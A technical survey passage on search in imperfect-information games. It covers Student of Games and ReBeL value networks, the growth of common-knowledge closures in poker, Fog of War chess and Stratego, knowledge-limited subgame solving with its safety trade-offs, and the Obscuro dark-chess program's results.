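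While playing against itself, the program saves some of the situations it queried the network about. It later solves them in separate searches and trains the network on the results. Those searches also query the network, and the program saves a fraction of these queries too. The network therefore also learns about situations that a search considers but that never arise in the game.

Student of Games uses a form of continual resolving during play. Schmid and colleagues prove that after an initial solve and $D$ further solves, exploitability is at most

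$$(5D+2)\left(F\epsilon+NU\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the network's values, $F$ is a limit on the number of positions at the edge, and $N$ is a limit on the number of information sets inside the search tree. $U$ is the largest difference in value between two strategies, $A$ is the largest number of actions, and $T$ is the number of iterations. The bound still holds if the program searches longer in a real game than it did in training, whereas ReBeL's proof requires the same search in both.

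The program's results varied by game:

- **Chess:** it was stronger than the chess program Stockfish running on four threads for one second per move, but weaker than AlphaZero, which plays only perfect-information games.
- **Go:** it easily beat older programs but won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, even with twice as many simulations.
- **Scotland Yard:** it won 55% of its games against PimBot, the strongest earlier program, while using 400 simulations per search against PimBot's 10 million.
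- **Poker:** it beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb per hand over 3.1 million hands.

The table compares the programs' results against Slumbot.

| Program | Values at the edge | Source of the values | Average win (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, rebuilt | depend on ranges | random situations | −63 |
| Modicum | several per position | blueprint | 11 |
| ReBeL | depend on ranges | self-play | 45 |
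| Supremus | depend on ranges | random situations | 176 |
| Student of Games | depend on ranges | self-play | 7 |

These were separate matches, so small differences mean little. The programs also differ in other ways. For example, Student of Games allows itself only one bet size per hand, picked at random between half the pot and the full pot. The table suggests that work on the details of poker matters at least as much as the source of the training data. But self-play is easier to apply to a new game, because researchers don't have to invent a new way to generate realistic situations.

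Networks of this type are still in use. The search in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) stops at a fixed depth and takes its counterfactual values from a trained network.

### An entry for every private holding

A value function that depends on ranges takes a probability for every private holding in the public state and returns a value for each. Chess needs only one entry per player. In Scotland Yard, the detectives' positions are public and the hidden player, Mr X, could be at any of 199 locations, so Student of Games uses 200 entries, one for the detectives and 199 for Mr X. In hold'em, it uses 2,652 entries for the two players' ranges. DeepStack shortens the list by grouping similar hands, but the groups have to be worked out for each game and can make the values less accurate.

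Brown and colleagues consider the size of ReBeL's input its most important limitation. The input grows in proportion to the number of information sets in a public state, which they say makes the method unworkable in games such as Recon Chess, where players cannot see each other's pieces and have very little common knowledge. Schmid and colleagues describe the same problem for Student of Games and suggest that a future version could work with a sample of the possible states.

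Offering the opponent a list of strategies avoids the long input. The network that Brown, Sandholm and Amos trained to estimate Modicum's values took only 34 numbers describing a position and returned four values. But the search leading up to the edge still has to include every private holding in the public state. A computer can handle that in hold'em, but Recon Chess has far too many private holdings.

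## When the closure grows to most of the game

Solving a public subgame starts with a list of every history in the common-knowledge closure, or in a public state that contains it. This list fits in memory for hold'em, but in many other games it is far too long to store, even when each player is almost certain of the true position.

### Why hold'em's closure stays small

Bets and shared cards are public in hold'em, so the closure contains one history for each way of dealing the private cards. Before the flop, there are

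$$\binom{52}{2}\binom{50}{2}=1{,}326\times1{,}225=1{,}624{,}350$$

of these. Betting adds none, and shared cards rule some out, which leaves 1,271,256 after the flop and 1,070,190 after the river.

The closure also fills up quickly. A player who has looked at their own cards can't tell 1,225 deals apart, one for each hand the opponent could have. With any of those hands, the opponent would in turn have to allow for 1,225 hands the player could have, which makes 1,500,625 deals. The only deals missing are those in which the opponent holds at least one of the player's actual cards, and the next level of knowledge adds them. Zhang and Sandholm noted in 2021 that the third level always completes the closure in poker games of this type.

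### Comparing a million pairs of hands

CFR has to go through these deals in every iteration. If nobody folds, it must compute how each of a player's hands does against the opponent's whole range. Once all five shared cards are out, each player has 1,081 possible hands, and there are over a million compatible pairs to compare.

In 2011, Johanson and colleagues found a much faster method while working out how to compute best responses in limit hold'em. The result of a showdown depends only on which hand is stronger, so the program sorts the hands by strength and goes through them from weakest to strongest. For each hand, it needs only the total probabilities of the opponent's weaker, equal and stronger hands, which it updates as it moves up the list. The work then grows in proportion to the number of hands one player can have rather than the number of pairs of hands.

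The program corrects the totals because the two players can't hold the same card. It subtracts the total probability of the opponent's hands that contain the player's first card, then does the same for the second card. This subtracts the hand containing both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. For example, of the 1,081 hands, 46 contain the first card, 46 contain the second and one contains both, so 1,081 − 46 − 46 + 1 = 990 remain possible.

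In practice, this made the comparison 7.7 times faster, including the time for sorting. Johanson and colleagues estimate that looking up the opponent's strategy once per public state, instead of once for each of the player's hands, gained another factor of about 110. Zhang and Sandholm say that tricks like these let a solver behave as if hold'em's closure contained only about 1,000 histories.

The savings matter even more with more players. Six players can receive their private cards in about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ ways, yet Pluribus could search during play. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) say in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that this search would not have been feasible without such poker-specific methods.

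These methods rely on hands having an order of strength, but arrangements of chess pieces have no such order. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2018) points out that a rook on one square can mean something very different from a rook on the next.

### Secret moves and secret observations

Hidden moves don't always make the closure large. In Scotland Yard, as Schmid and colleagues explain, the detectives see what type of transport Mr X takes each round, but see his location only in certain rounds. They may be unable to tell up to 199 locations apart. Mr X sees the whole board and can tell them all apart, so the chain stops after one step and the closure contains only what the detectives consider possible.

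The closure grows much faster when both players have secrets and neither can tell what the other has found out. Reconnaissance blind chess, called Recon Chess in the ReBeL paper, is an extreme case. Before each move, a player looks at a block of nine squares, which can be in any of 36 places on the board, and the opponent never learns for certain which block it was.

A player in this game has to consider what the opponent might know as well as where the pieces are. A player would never try a surprise attack if they assumed the opponent knew everything, and would take reckless risks if they assumed the opponent knew nothing. But the number of things the opponent could have looked at grows 36-fold each turn. Markowitz and colleagues calculate that after seven turns there are about 78 billion possibilities, even for a player who knows where every piece is.

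Markowitz and colleagues measured both kinds of uncertainty in games between simple programs. One program always looked where it expected to rule out the most positions. On average, it had to consider only 181 arrangements of the opponent's pieces, fewer than the 1,083 hands that a hold'em player faces on average. When they included the opponent's possible knowledge, the average rose to 1.3 × 10⁶⁸. This is a rough estimate, and the longest games dominate it because the factor of 36 applies again every turn. It also counts only the possibilities that one player can't tell apart. They say the closure can often include most of the game.

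How much a player knows also depends on how both sides play. A program that looked at random squares had so many positions to track that the researchers' computer ran out of memory after six turns. Players may pass, and a player generally had more positions to consider when the opponent passed more often, because it is almost impossible to confirm that nothing has moved.

### N-matching pennies

A closure can be huge even if each player is almost certain about everything. Zhang and Sandholm invented a game called N-matching pennies to show this. Chance picks a whole number $n$ from 1 to $N$ with equal probability. Player 1 learns $n/2$ rounded down, and player 2 learns $(n+1)/2$ rounded down. Both then choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 scores $n$ if both choose heads, $N-n$ if both choose tails, and 0 otherwise.

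With $N=6$, the players see the following:

| Number picked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 2 sees | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each player can always narrow the number down to at most two possibilities. But player 2 cannot tell 1 from 2, player 1 cannot tell 2 from 3, player 2 cannot tell 3 from 4, and so on to the end of the row. The closure of any number therefore contains all six.

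The same thing happens for any $N$. Suppose $N$ is a million and the number is 500,000. Player 1 knows that it is 500,000 or 500,001, and player 2 knows that it is 499,999 or 500,000, so both are certain that it isn't 1. Each further level of knowledge adds only one number at either end, so it takes 499,999 steps to get from 500,000 down to 1. But the closure includes every number that can be reached in any number of steps, so it includes all million.

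The links also affect how the players should act. Player 1's best choice after seeing 250,000 depends on what player 2 does at two observations. Player 2's choice at each of those depends on player 1's choices at the neighbouring observations, and so on along the chain. An exact solver therefore has no obvious place to cut the chain.

In poker, a player's cards reveal almost nothing about the opponent's, so the closure takes in every hand the opponent could have at the first step. In N-matching pennies, both players instead observe the same thing slightly differently. Each information set overlaps the next, forming a chain that can extend across the whole game.

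### Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess combines hidden moves with overlapping observations. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. If an enemy piece blocks a pawn, the pawn's owner knows that the square is occupied but not by which piece. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, and nobody announces check.

Two moves each are enough to produce long chains of confusion. Suppose White has moved both knights, to c3 and h3, and Black has advanced two pawns, to g5 and d5. White's knights attack both pawns, so White knows the whole position. Black can see the knight on h3 because Black's bishop attacks it, but can't tell what White's other move was. It might have been a pawn move to a3. If it had been, White would see the pawn on g5 but not the one on d5, and would have to consider other moves Black could have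 made. Some of those moves would give Black a different view of the board, and the chain would continue.

Zhang and Sandholm compare this position with one in which White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on h3, while Black has a pawn on e5 and the queen on h4. No player could mistake one for the other, but a computer search found that the shortest chain of confusions connecting them has nine steps. If the first position is the real one, everyone knows that it isn't the second, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on for eight levels. The statement is false at the ninth level, so it isn't common knowledge. The most distant linked positions at this stage are ten steps apart.

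Later in the game, the number of positions can become enormous. Zhang and Sandholm show this with a game in which both sides spend their first eight moves advancing every pawn two squares. The pawns then face each other in two full rows across the middle of the board, and each player moves their other pieces behind their own row. Neither side can see past the opponent's pawns. A knight can jump over its own pawns, but only as far as the opponent's row.

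Each player has 24 squares behind the pawns, half of them light and half dark. One bishop must be on a light square and the other on a dark one, which gives 12 × 12 possibilities. The king, queen, two knights and two rooks share the other 22 squares. Since swapping the knights or the rooks changes nothing, the total is

$$12\times12\times\frac{22\cdot21\cdot20\cdot19\cdot18\cdot17}{2\cdot2}\approx 1.9\times10^{9}.$$

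White knows where its own pieces are, but Black's could be in any of these roughly 2 billion arrangements. An information set can therefore be at least this large. The closure has to include every combination of the two sides' arrangements, so it contains the square of this number, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions. A computer that listed a billion positions per second would need more than a century to list them all. There are many more histories than positions, because players can reach the same position by making their moves in different orders.

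Such extremes are rare in actual play, because both sides try to see as much as they can. In 1,000 games played by Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro, an average of 17,264 positions were possible at a time. The number can jump from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves. But even an information set of average size can lead to a large closure. If the opponent were equally unsure in each of the 17,264 positions, the next level of knowledge could add as many as about 300 million more positions.

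### Stratego and card games

In Stratego, a board game in which two armies try to capture each other's flag, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the first move. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at over 10³³. Neither player knows the other's arrangement at first, so the closure contains every pair of arrangements, over 10⁶⁶ in total.

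| Game | Most possibilities for one player | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland Yard | 199 | 199 |
| N-matching pennies with $N$ = 1 million | 2 | 1 million |
| Hold'em before the flop | 1,225 | 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess behind locked pawns | about 2 × 10⁹ | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Stratego before the first move | over 10³³ | over 10⁶⁶ |

In the last three games, the closure is roughly the square of what one player has to consider. Hold'em is manageable because its information sets are small. The first two rows show that the size of the information sets alone doesn't determine the size of the closure, since N-matching pennies has the smallest information sets in the table but a closure thousands of times larger than Scotland Yard's.

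Large numbers of hidden cards cause the same difficulty. In Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions, a battle starts with about 2¹⁰¹ (2.5 × 10³⁰) possible hidden states, according to *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026). The Chinese card game dou dizhu has over 3 × 10²⁴ possible deals, according to Sokota and colleagues.

### How hard it is to find the possible histories

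A program must also work out which histories belong on the list. Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023), in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, studied how hard this is when the program knows the rules and everything that has happened in public. They count a method as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of public observations.

In the worst case, finding even one possible history is hard. A game built to show this works roughly as follows. Player 1 secretly sets a row of switches to on or off. After each later turn, a public announcement names three switches with a setting for each, and at least one of the three settings is correct. To find a possible history, a program has to find settings for the whole row that agree with every announcement. This is the 3-SAT problem, which no efficient method can solve in every case unless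 P = NP. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show that any particular popular game is this hard.

Listing all the possible histories in a public state is efficient exactly when the game is sparse. Solinas and colleagues call a game sparse if the number of histories in a public state grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's length. In a sparse game, a program can start at the beginning and extend its list one observation at a time, dropping every history that doesn't fit. The list stays small throughout because each partial list contains the histories of an earlier public state. If a game isn't sparse, no method can list the histories efficiently, because writing them out takes too long.

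Hold'em is sparse, and would remain so with a larger deck as long as each player received two cards. If the number of cards per player also grew, the number of deals would grow exponentially. But the definition covers only how fast the list grows, not whether it fits on a computer. Skat and Hearts have fixed decks, which limit the number of deals, but that limit is too high for current hardware.

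Zhang and Sandholm know of no efficient way to tell whether two given histories in Fog of War chess belong to the same closure, so a program might have to list the whole closure to find out.

Finding one history can be easy even when there are too many to list. In games such as bridge, players must follow suit if they can, so a player who doesn't follow suit must have no cards of that suit. Suppose two players have three unknown cards each, and the six cards are three spades, one heart and two clubs. If the first player has no clubs and the second has no hearts, the first must hold two spades and the heart, and the second one spade and both clubs. Giving the first player any two of the three spades produces a possible deal. Solinas and colleagues show that a standard method for routing flows through a network can find such a deal efficiently for any number of suits and players.

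Their program generates other deals from that one by repeatedly swapping cards between players without breaking any of the known restrictions. It accepts or rejects each swap according to how likely the new deal is under the players' strategies. In the long run, each deal appears with the correct probability, and the program never needs the full list of deals.

Solinas and colleagues tested this on Oh Hell, a card game in which players predict how many tricks they will win. In a public state with 544,320 possible histories, the program estimated the average result well from 400 sampled deals, using about 8,000 swaps. With a full deck, one public state can have over 10⁶¹ histories. They have not proved that the sampling stays fast at that size, and they caution that such accurate estimates don't necessarily lead to better play.

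## Searching only the states close to the current one

Most histories in a large closure are many steps of confusion away from the current one. In 2021, Zhang and Sandholm proposed leaving the distant ones out of the search. This makes search possible in games as large as Fog of War chess, but the search loses the safety guarantee of resolving.

### Order-k knowledge

We link two histories whenever at least one player can't tell them apart. The distance between two histories is the smallest number of links on a path between them. For an information set $I$, the order-$k$ knowledge set $I^k$ contains every history fewer than $k$ links away from some history in $I$, so $I^1$ is $I$ itself. With no limit on the number of links, we get the common-knowledge closure of $I$.

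Take N-matching pennies with six numbers, and suppose player 1's observation leaves 2 and 3 as the possible numbers.

| Set | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 2, 3 | Player 1 considers these possible |
| Order 2 | 1 to 4 | Player 1 knows that player 2 will look no further than these |
| Order 3 | 1 to 5 | The same, with one more level of "knows that the other knows" |
| Order 4 | 1 to 6 | The closure |

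With a million numbers, the order-2 set would still have only four.

### How knowledge-limited subgame solving works

Knowledge-limited subgame solving (KLSS) can use any odd order $k$. Zhang and Sandholm mostly study $k=1$, and "KLSS" refers to that version from here on. It has five steps:

1. The program lists the histories in its current information set and looks for a new strategy only there and in what follows.
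2. It freezes its strategy everywhere else, which means that it assumes it would follow the blueprint.
3. It removes everything outside the order-2 set. The opponent's best play there depends only on frozen strategies, so the new solution can't change it.
4. This leaves the histories that are in the order-2 set but not in the current information set. The program knows they are false, but the opponent may not. For each way the opponent could play, the program calculates what these histories would pay on average against the blueprint. It adds the results to the opponent's payoffs and then removes the histories too.
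5. It adds a resolving or Maxmargin gadget, with limits from the blueprint, and solves the result.

The fourth step matters because the opponent must choose one action for all the histories they can't tell apart. In the six-number game, player 1 scores $n$ when both choose heads and $6-n$ when both choose tails. Suppose that under the blueprint, player 1 chooses heads 20% of the time when the number is 2 or 3, and half the time otherwise. The program plays as player 1, sees that the number is 2 or 3, and searches for a better probability $x$ of choosing heads. It removes 5 and 6 and freezes its strategy for 1 and 4.

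| Numbers player 2 considers possible | Player 2's choice | Player 1's score from the frozen number | Player 1's score from the number being solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | heads | 0.5 | $2x$ |
| 1, 2 | tails | 2.5 | $4(1-x)$ |
| 3, 4 | heads | 2 | $3x$ |
| 3, 4 | tails | 1 | $3(1-x)$ |

By choosing heads against the blueprint, player 2 can hold player 1's total to 0.9 in the first pair of numbers and 2.6 in the second. Maxmargin selects the $x$ that raises both totals by the largest equal amount. Here $x$ is 36%, which raises each total by 0.32.

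If the program had left out 1 and 4 instead of freezing them, it would have chosen heads 56% of the time. Player 2 could then have switched to tails in the second pair and reduced player 1's payoff to 2.32, less than player 1 gets with the blueprint. The program would not have accounted for this switch because player 2's incentive to choose tails comes partly from the number 4.

### How separate corrections add up

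The program in this example corrected its play for one information set on the assumption that it would follow the blueprint in all the others. But it would also search in those if it reached them. Zhang and Sandholm use another guessing game to show how much damage this mismatch can do.

Chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and shows it only to the program. Both players then choose heads or tails at the same time. The opponent wins 1 if the choices match, and the program wins 1 if they don't. The number has no effect on the payoffs. The blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time with every number, so an opponent who always chooses heads wins an average of 0.04 per game.

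Suppose the program sees the number 17 and runs KLSS. It treats its play with the other 99 numbers as fixed at 52% heads. Even if it always chooses tails with 17, it will still choose heads 51.48% of the time overall, which is closer to even. Always choosing tails is therefore the best correction, and it lowers the average loss to 0.0296.

The same calculation gives the same answer for every other number. The program sees only one number per game, but the opponent doesn't know which, so the opponent faces a strategy that has changed for all 100 numbers.

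| Numbers switched to tails | Overall frequency of heads | Program's average loss against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 51.48% | 0.0296 |
| 4 | 49.92% | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 47.84% | 0.0432 |
| 100 | 0% | 1 |

Four switches would have almost removed the error, but eight leave the program worse off than the blueprint. After all 100 switches, the program always chooses tails and loses every game to an opponent who does the same. A similar mistake occurs when two subgames each use the same gift in full. Common-knowledge solving avoids the mistake here because it puts all 100 numbers into one subgame and corrects the overall frequency once.

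The danger is greatest when a blueprint makes the same mistake everywhere. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of a poker blueprint that folds slightly too often. KLSS might correct for the whole error in every situation, so the program would fold far too rarely.

### Saving solutions for later games

Zhang and Sandholm prove three partial guarantees. One is that the blueprint's exploitability never rises if the program permanently adds each solution to the blueprint but doesn't use that solution until the next game.

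In the 100-number game, the program might see 17, save "always tails" for that number and still choose heads 52% of the time in the current game. When it later sees a different number, it starts from the corrected blueprint, which chooses heads 51.48% of the time overall. After it has seen four different numbers, it will always choose tails with three of them and choose heads 8% of the time with the fourth. The overall frequency of heads is then exactly 50%, so no further correction is needed.

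The delay is necessary because the number in the current game determines which correction the program computes. If the program used each correction immediately, the opponent would again face all 100 corrections together.

The drawback is that search never helps in the game for which the program runs it. The program must also store every solution, which Zhang and Sandholm consider practical only if players tend to follow a fairly small number of paths through the game.

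### Searching in only some situations

The program can use its solutions immediately if it limits where it searches. Two of its information sets conflict if the opponent could confuse a history in one with a history in the other. Before the game, the program chooses a group of information sets in which no two conflict, and it runs KLSS only there. It may search at a later decision only if it searched at every earlier decision of its own on the way there. At most one solve then affects each of the opponent's information sets, so corrections from different solves can't add up. If the blueprint was within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium, the new strategy is too.

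The program can choose the group at random, so that every information set has some chance of a search. How large that chance can be depends on the game:

- In the 100-number game, all the numbers conflict with each other, so the program can search with any given number only 1% of the time.
- In N-matching pennies, each information set conflicts only with its neighbours in the chain. The program can choose every other one, so it can search half the time.
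- In a perfect-information game, nothing conflicts and the program can always search.

The rest of the time, the program has to follow the blueprint. It also has to identify which information sets in the closure conflict with each other, but in a game like Fog of War chess the closure is too large to explore.

### Affine equilibrium

The third guarantee applies even when KLSS is used everywhere, but its conclusion is weaker. An affine equilibrium strategy is a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies whose weights add up to 1, though some may be negative.

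For example, suppose the program secretly chooses heads or tails. The opponent can decline to guess, which pays 0, or guess, which wins 1 if correct and loses 3 if wrong. The opponent's only equilibrium strategy is to decline. The program is in equilibrium if it chooses heads between 25% and 75% of the time, because guessing then never pays. Always choosing heads is not an equilibrium strategy, but it is an affine equilibrium strategy, since

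$$1.5\times75\%-0.5\times25\%=100\%.$$

An opponent who always declines gains nothing from the change. An opponent who always guesses heads now wins 1 per game, but would lose 3 per game if the program switched to tails.

KLSS could produce this strategy if the program also saw a private number from 1 to 100. Suppose the blueprint chooses heads half the time for each number. Always choosing heads for one number raises the overall frequency of heads to only 50.5%, which does no harm, so the solver may make that change. It may then do the same for every other number.

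Zhang and Sandholm prove that if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, running KLSS at every information set gives an affine equilibrium strategy. They also prove that such a strategy does as well as an equilibrium strategy against any opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. An opponent can therefore exploit it only by taking a risk, as with the guess of heads.

The guarantee applies only when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, which search could not improve anyway. The blueprint that chose heads 52% of the time was close to equilibrium, but KLSS turned it into a strategy that lost every game.

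The proofs of the second and third guarantees apply only to $k=1$. At higher orders, the solver also changes the program's strategy at information sets that play can no longer reach, and the program may never use those changes. Common-knowledge solving has its own safety proofs, but Zhang and Sandholm leave the orders in between as an open question.

### Tests on medium-sized games

Because KLSS has no general guarantee, Zhang and Sandholm measured exploitability before and after using it at every information set. They deliberately weakened the blueprints by making them play every action, however bad, some of the time. The resulting mistakes are systematic, which is the kind that should cause KLSS the most trouble. The table gives exploitability, with payoffs scaled to between −1 and 1, and the average number of histories in an information set and in a closure.

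| Game | Blueprint | After KLSS | Average information set | Average closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex on a 2 × 2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 | 5.2 | 29.6 |
| Goofspiel, four cards, random prize order | 0.171 | 0.077 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Goofspiel, four cards, increasing prizes | 0.17 | 0 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Liar's Dice with five-sided dice | 0.181 | 0.125 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
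| 100-matching pennies | 0.0013 | 0.0098 | 3.6 | 36.0 |

Exploitability fell in every game except 100-matching pennies, where it rose more than sevenfold. It also fell in three more poker tests, in which the blueprint had to bet or fold too often. When Zhang and Sandholm started from an exact equilibrium, KLSS did not make it worse in any of the games.

These results are encouraging, but the games are tiny. In Kuhn poker, Leduc and Liar's Dice, the order-3 set contains the whole closure, so KLSS leaves out only histories that are very close to the current one. KLSS failed in 100-matching pennies, which has by far the longest chains of confusion of the games tested. We therefore can't tell from these tests how often KLSS would do harm in a game like Fog of War chess.

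### A safe version

In *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023) developed Safe-1-KLSS, a version of KLSS, and proved it safe. According to Zhang and Sandholm, Safe-1-KLSS requires the new subgame strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every strategy the opponent could use. Ordinary KLSS only limits what the opponent can earn with a best response at each of their information sets.

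The stricter rule prevents the failure in the 100-number game. With the number 17, choosing heads less than 52% of the time would do worse against an opponent who always chooses tails, and choosing it more often would do worse against one who always chooses heads. The program therefore has to keep choosing heads 52% of the time with every number, so its average loss stays at 0.04 instead of rising to 1. In general, if no single change does worse against any opponent strategy, all the changes together can't either.

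The example also shows that the program can't correct even an obvious imbalance. It can still remove plain mistakes, such as player 2's forfeits in the Coin Toss blueprint, since guessing is never worse than forfeiting. But Zhang and Sandholm object that the rule keeps play close to the blueprint and greatly reduces the value of search, especially when the blueprint is bad. They add that it leaves out every history outside the current information set, which would prevent their chess program from finding long bluffs.

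Liu and colleagues reduced the subgame further with opponent-limited subgame solving, which restricts how the opponent can reach the subgame and act in it, while keeping some safety in the limit. In medium-sized poker games, both methods were orders of magnitude faster than common-knowledge solving. The opponent-limited method also significantly improved a program for two-player Mahjong, a game too large for common-knowledge solving.

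### The 2021 dark chess program

Zhang and Sandholm first used KLSS at full scale in a program for dark chess, another name for Fog of War chess. Computing a blueprint for the whole game was not feasible, so the program used the strategy from its previous search instead. It searched to a limited depth and used Stockfish 13, a chess engine that assumes both players can see everything, to evaluate the positions where the search stopped.

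Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that using a single value per position is not theoretically sound. They argue that this matters less in dark chess, where the value of a position depends mainly on how many pieces each side has left, which both players know.

The program kept a list of every position consistent with what it had seen, rarely more than 10 million. It could search from only a small sample of them. If its previous search tree contained fewer than 200 of the positions on the current list, it added others at random to reach that number. For each added position, it assumed that the opponent knew exactly where all the pieces were. It also slightly favored moves that would reveal information, to keep the list short enough to store.

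Because the search depth was limited, the program stopped accounting for some of the uncertainty as play continued. Once play passed the end of an earlier search, the program no longer considered the alternative positions from that search. Zhang and Sandholm compare this to assuming that the opponent knew the exact position a certain number of moves ago.

In 100 games, the program scored 59.5 points against 40.5 for a simpler version that considered hidden information only one move ahead. One of the researchers, rated about 1,700 on the website chess.com, played the program more than 20 times and won only two games. The program lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the world's highest-rated player. It often gained a large advantage against him but then played too pessimistically in the endgame.

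### Obscuro and unfrozen solving

Zhang and Sandholm's later program, Obscuro, uses knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving (KLUSS). Like KLSS, KLUSS removes everything outside the order-2 set, but it lets the solver choose a new strategy at the histories that KLSS would freeze. Zhang and Sandholm describe this as pretending that the order-2 set is the whole closure.

In the six-number game, the program would now also choose how to play with 1 and 4. With the same blueprint and Maxmargin, it would choose heads 21% of the time with its own possible numbers, 2 and 3, while planning to choose heads every time with 1 and 62% of the time with 4. It plans for 4 without including 5, even though player 1 can't tell those numbers apart. If the number really were 4, the program would search from a different information set and might choose something else, so KLUSS has no safety guarantee either.

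Zhang and Sandholm unfroze these histories for practical reasons. The 2021 program used linear programming, which ran faster when frozen histories became fixed payoffs, but Obscuro uses a version of CFR that has to keep those histories in its tree anyway. The strategy from the previous move is also poor deep in the tree, which the earlier search barely explored, so there is little reason to preserve it.

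Keeping the histories also lets Obscuro find longer bluffs. In one game against itself, White used a bishop to capture a piece on d6, a square White knew Black was defending. Black couldn't see White's queen and had to consider that it might be protecting the bishop from d1. If it was, Black could have lost its own queen by recapturing. The bluff works because Black must consider positions that White knows are false. The 2021 program dropped such positions from its tree once play had passed the depth of the search. Obscuro can keep them and continue searching from them.

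On each move, Obscuro repeats the following process:

1. It updates its list of possible positions.
2. It builds a tree from its previous search and, if that contains too few of the current possibilities, adds random positions from the list to reach a total of up to 256.
3. It runs CFR on the tree while adding promising new moves, as Student of Games does, with values from Stockfish 14.
4. When time runs out, it chooses among at most three moves from its final strategy.

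When Obscuro has five seconds per move, its search tree averages about 1.1 million nodes and a depth of 10.7 single moves. It played its games against people on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

### Results against programs and people

Zhang and Sandholm played Obscuro against the 2021 program 1,000 times. Obscuro won 834 games, drew 33 and lost 133, for a score of 85.1%.

Obscuro then played 117 games against people with chess.com ratings from 1,450 to 2,006. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 games because of disconnections, opponents who left early, opponents who clearly lost on purpose and similar problems. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. It also beat the top-rated player on the site's Fog of War blitz list 16–4. They played over two days, so the player had a night to study the first ten games. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this lopsided, in either direction,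 would occur about 1.2% of the time.

To find out which parts of Obscuro mattered, Zhang and Sandholm also played it against versions of itself with one part changed.

| Change to the opponent | Full Obscuro's score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen histories, as in KLSS | 58.0% | 1,000 |
| Looser limits on choosing moves at random | 70.2% | 1,000 |
| Both players explore when the tree grows | 53.3% | 10,000 |
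| Equal weights for the opponent's information sets in the resolving gadget | 53.3% | 10,000 |
| Simple evaluation based on material and visible squares | 81.9% | 1,000 |

Unfreezing helped, but the limit on random moves made a larger difference. Obscuro's strength also depended heavily on Stockfish. Even with the simple evaluation in place of Stockfish, it scored 55.0% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish, so the search had also improved.

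The fourth row concerns the same choice that Kubíček and colleagues studied in common-knowledge subgames. Obscuro's weighting is half uniform and half based on how likely each of the opponent's information sets was under the previous strategy. Kubíček and colleagues say that the principles behind their refinement also apply to knowledge-limited solving.

### Playing strength and exploitability

These matches show that Obscuro is very strong, but not that it is hard to exploit. Twenty games gave the top-rated player little chance to look for a systematic weakness, let alone work out a best response. The 58.0% score shows that unfreezing helps against a version that freezes, but the version that freezes might be harder to exploit for an opponent who knew the program's strategy.

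The limit on random moves shows why the two can differ. Zhang and Sandholm point out that if a player's moves are completely predictable, an opponent who knows the strategy always knows where the pieces are and is essentially playing ordinary chess. Obscuro still chooses at random among up to three moves when it classifies its strategy as safe. Otherwise, it always plays the move with the highest probability in its final strategy. This rule brought a large gain in matches against a version without it, but nobody has measured how much it would help an opponent who could predict the moves.

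Zhang and Sandholm did not measure Obscuro's exploitability. The program never computes a strategy for the whole game, only partial strategies that it replaces on every move. They note that this makes it strange even to ask whether a new strategy is more exploitable than the last one. They expect KLUSS to help most when the earlier strategy is poor, as it usually is deep in Obscuro's tree, but they call this argument heuristic.

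Kubicek and colleagues tested unfrozen solving in games small enough for them to measure exploitability. Their version started only from the histories in the player's own information set and assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint. They used it at every decision in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship. It reduced exploitability when the blueprint was highly exploitable. In larger games, where they could only play matches against the blueprint, common-knowledge solving did better with more computation, while knowledge-limited solving seemed to do worse.

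## Search that starts from a learned policy

Obscuro evaluates positions with the chess engine Stockfish, and few other games with large closures have a comparable engine. A more general approach is to train a neural network through self-play and use search during the game to correct its mistakes. The network takes what a player knows and returns a probability for each action. This policy is the blueprint, and a program can query it at any point in the game without listing the closure.

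Such networks can still make obvious mistakes. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) describes a Battleships position on a 5 × 5 board in which only five squares are worth shooting at. After three days of training, the paper's network aimed at one of them less than 45% of the time.

Search without a learned policy can play worse than a trained agent, though. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), a search that redealt the unseen cards before every simulated game won 26% of its games against an expert opponent with 120 simulations per move. Trained agents did better against the same opponent, and they won 66% to 69% of their games against the search when it used 60 simulations per move.

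### One more step of training

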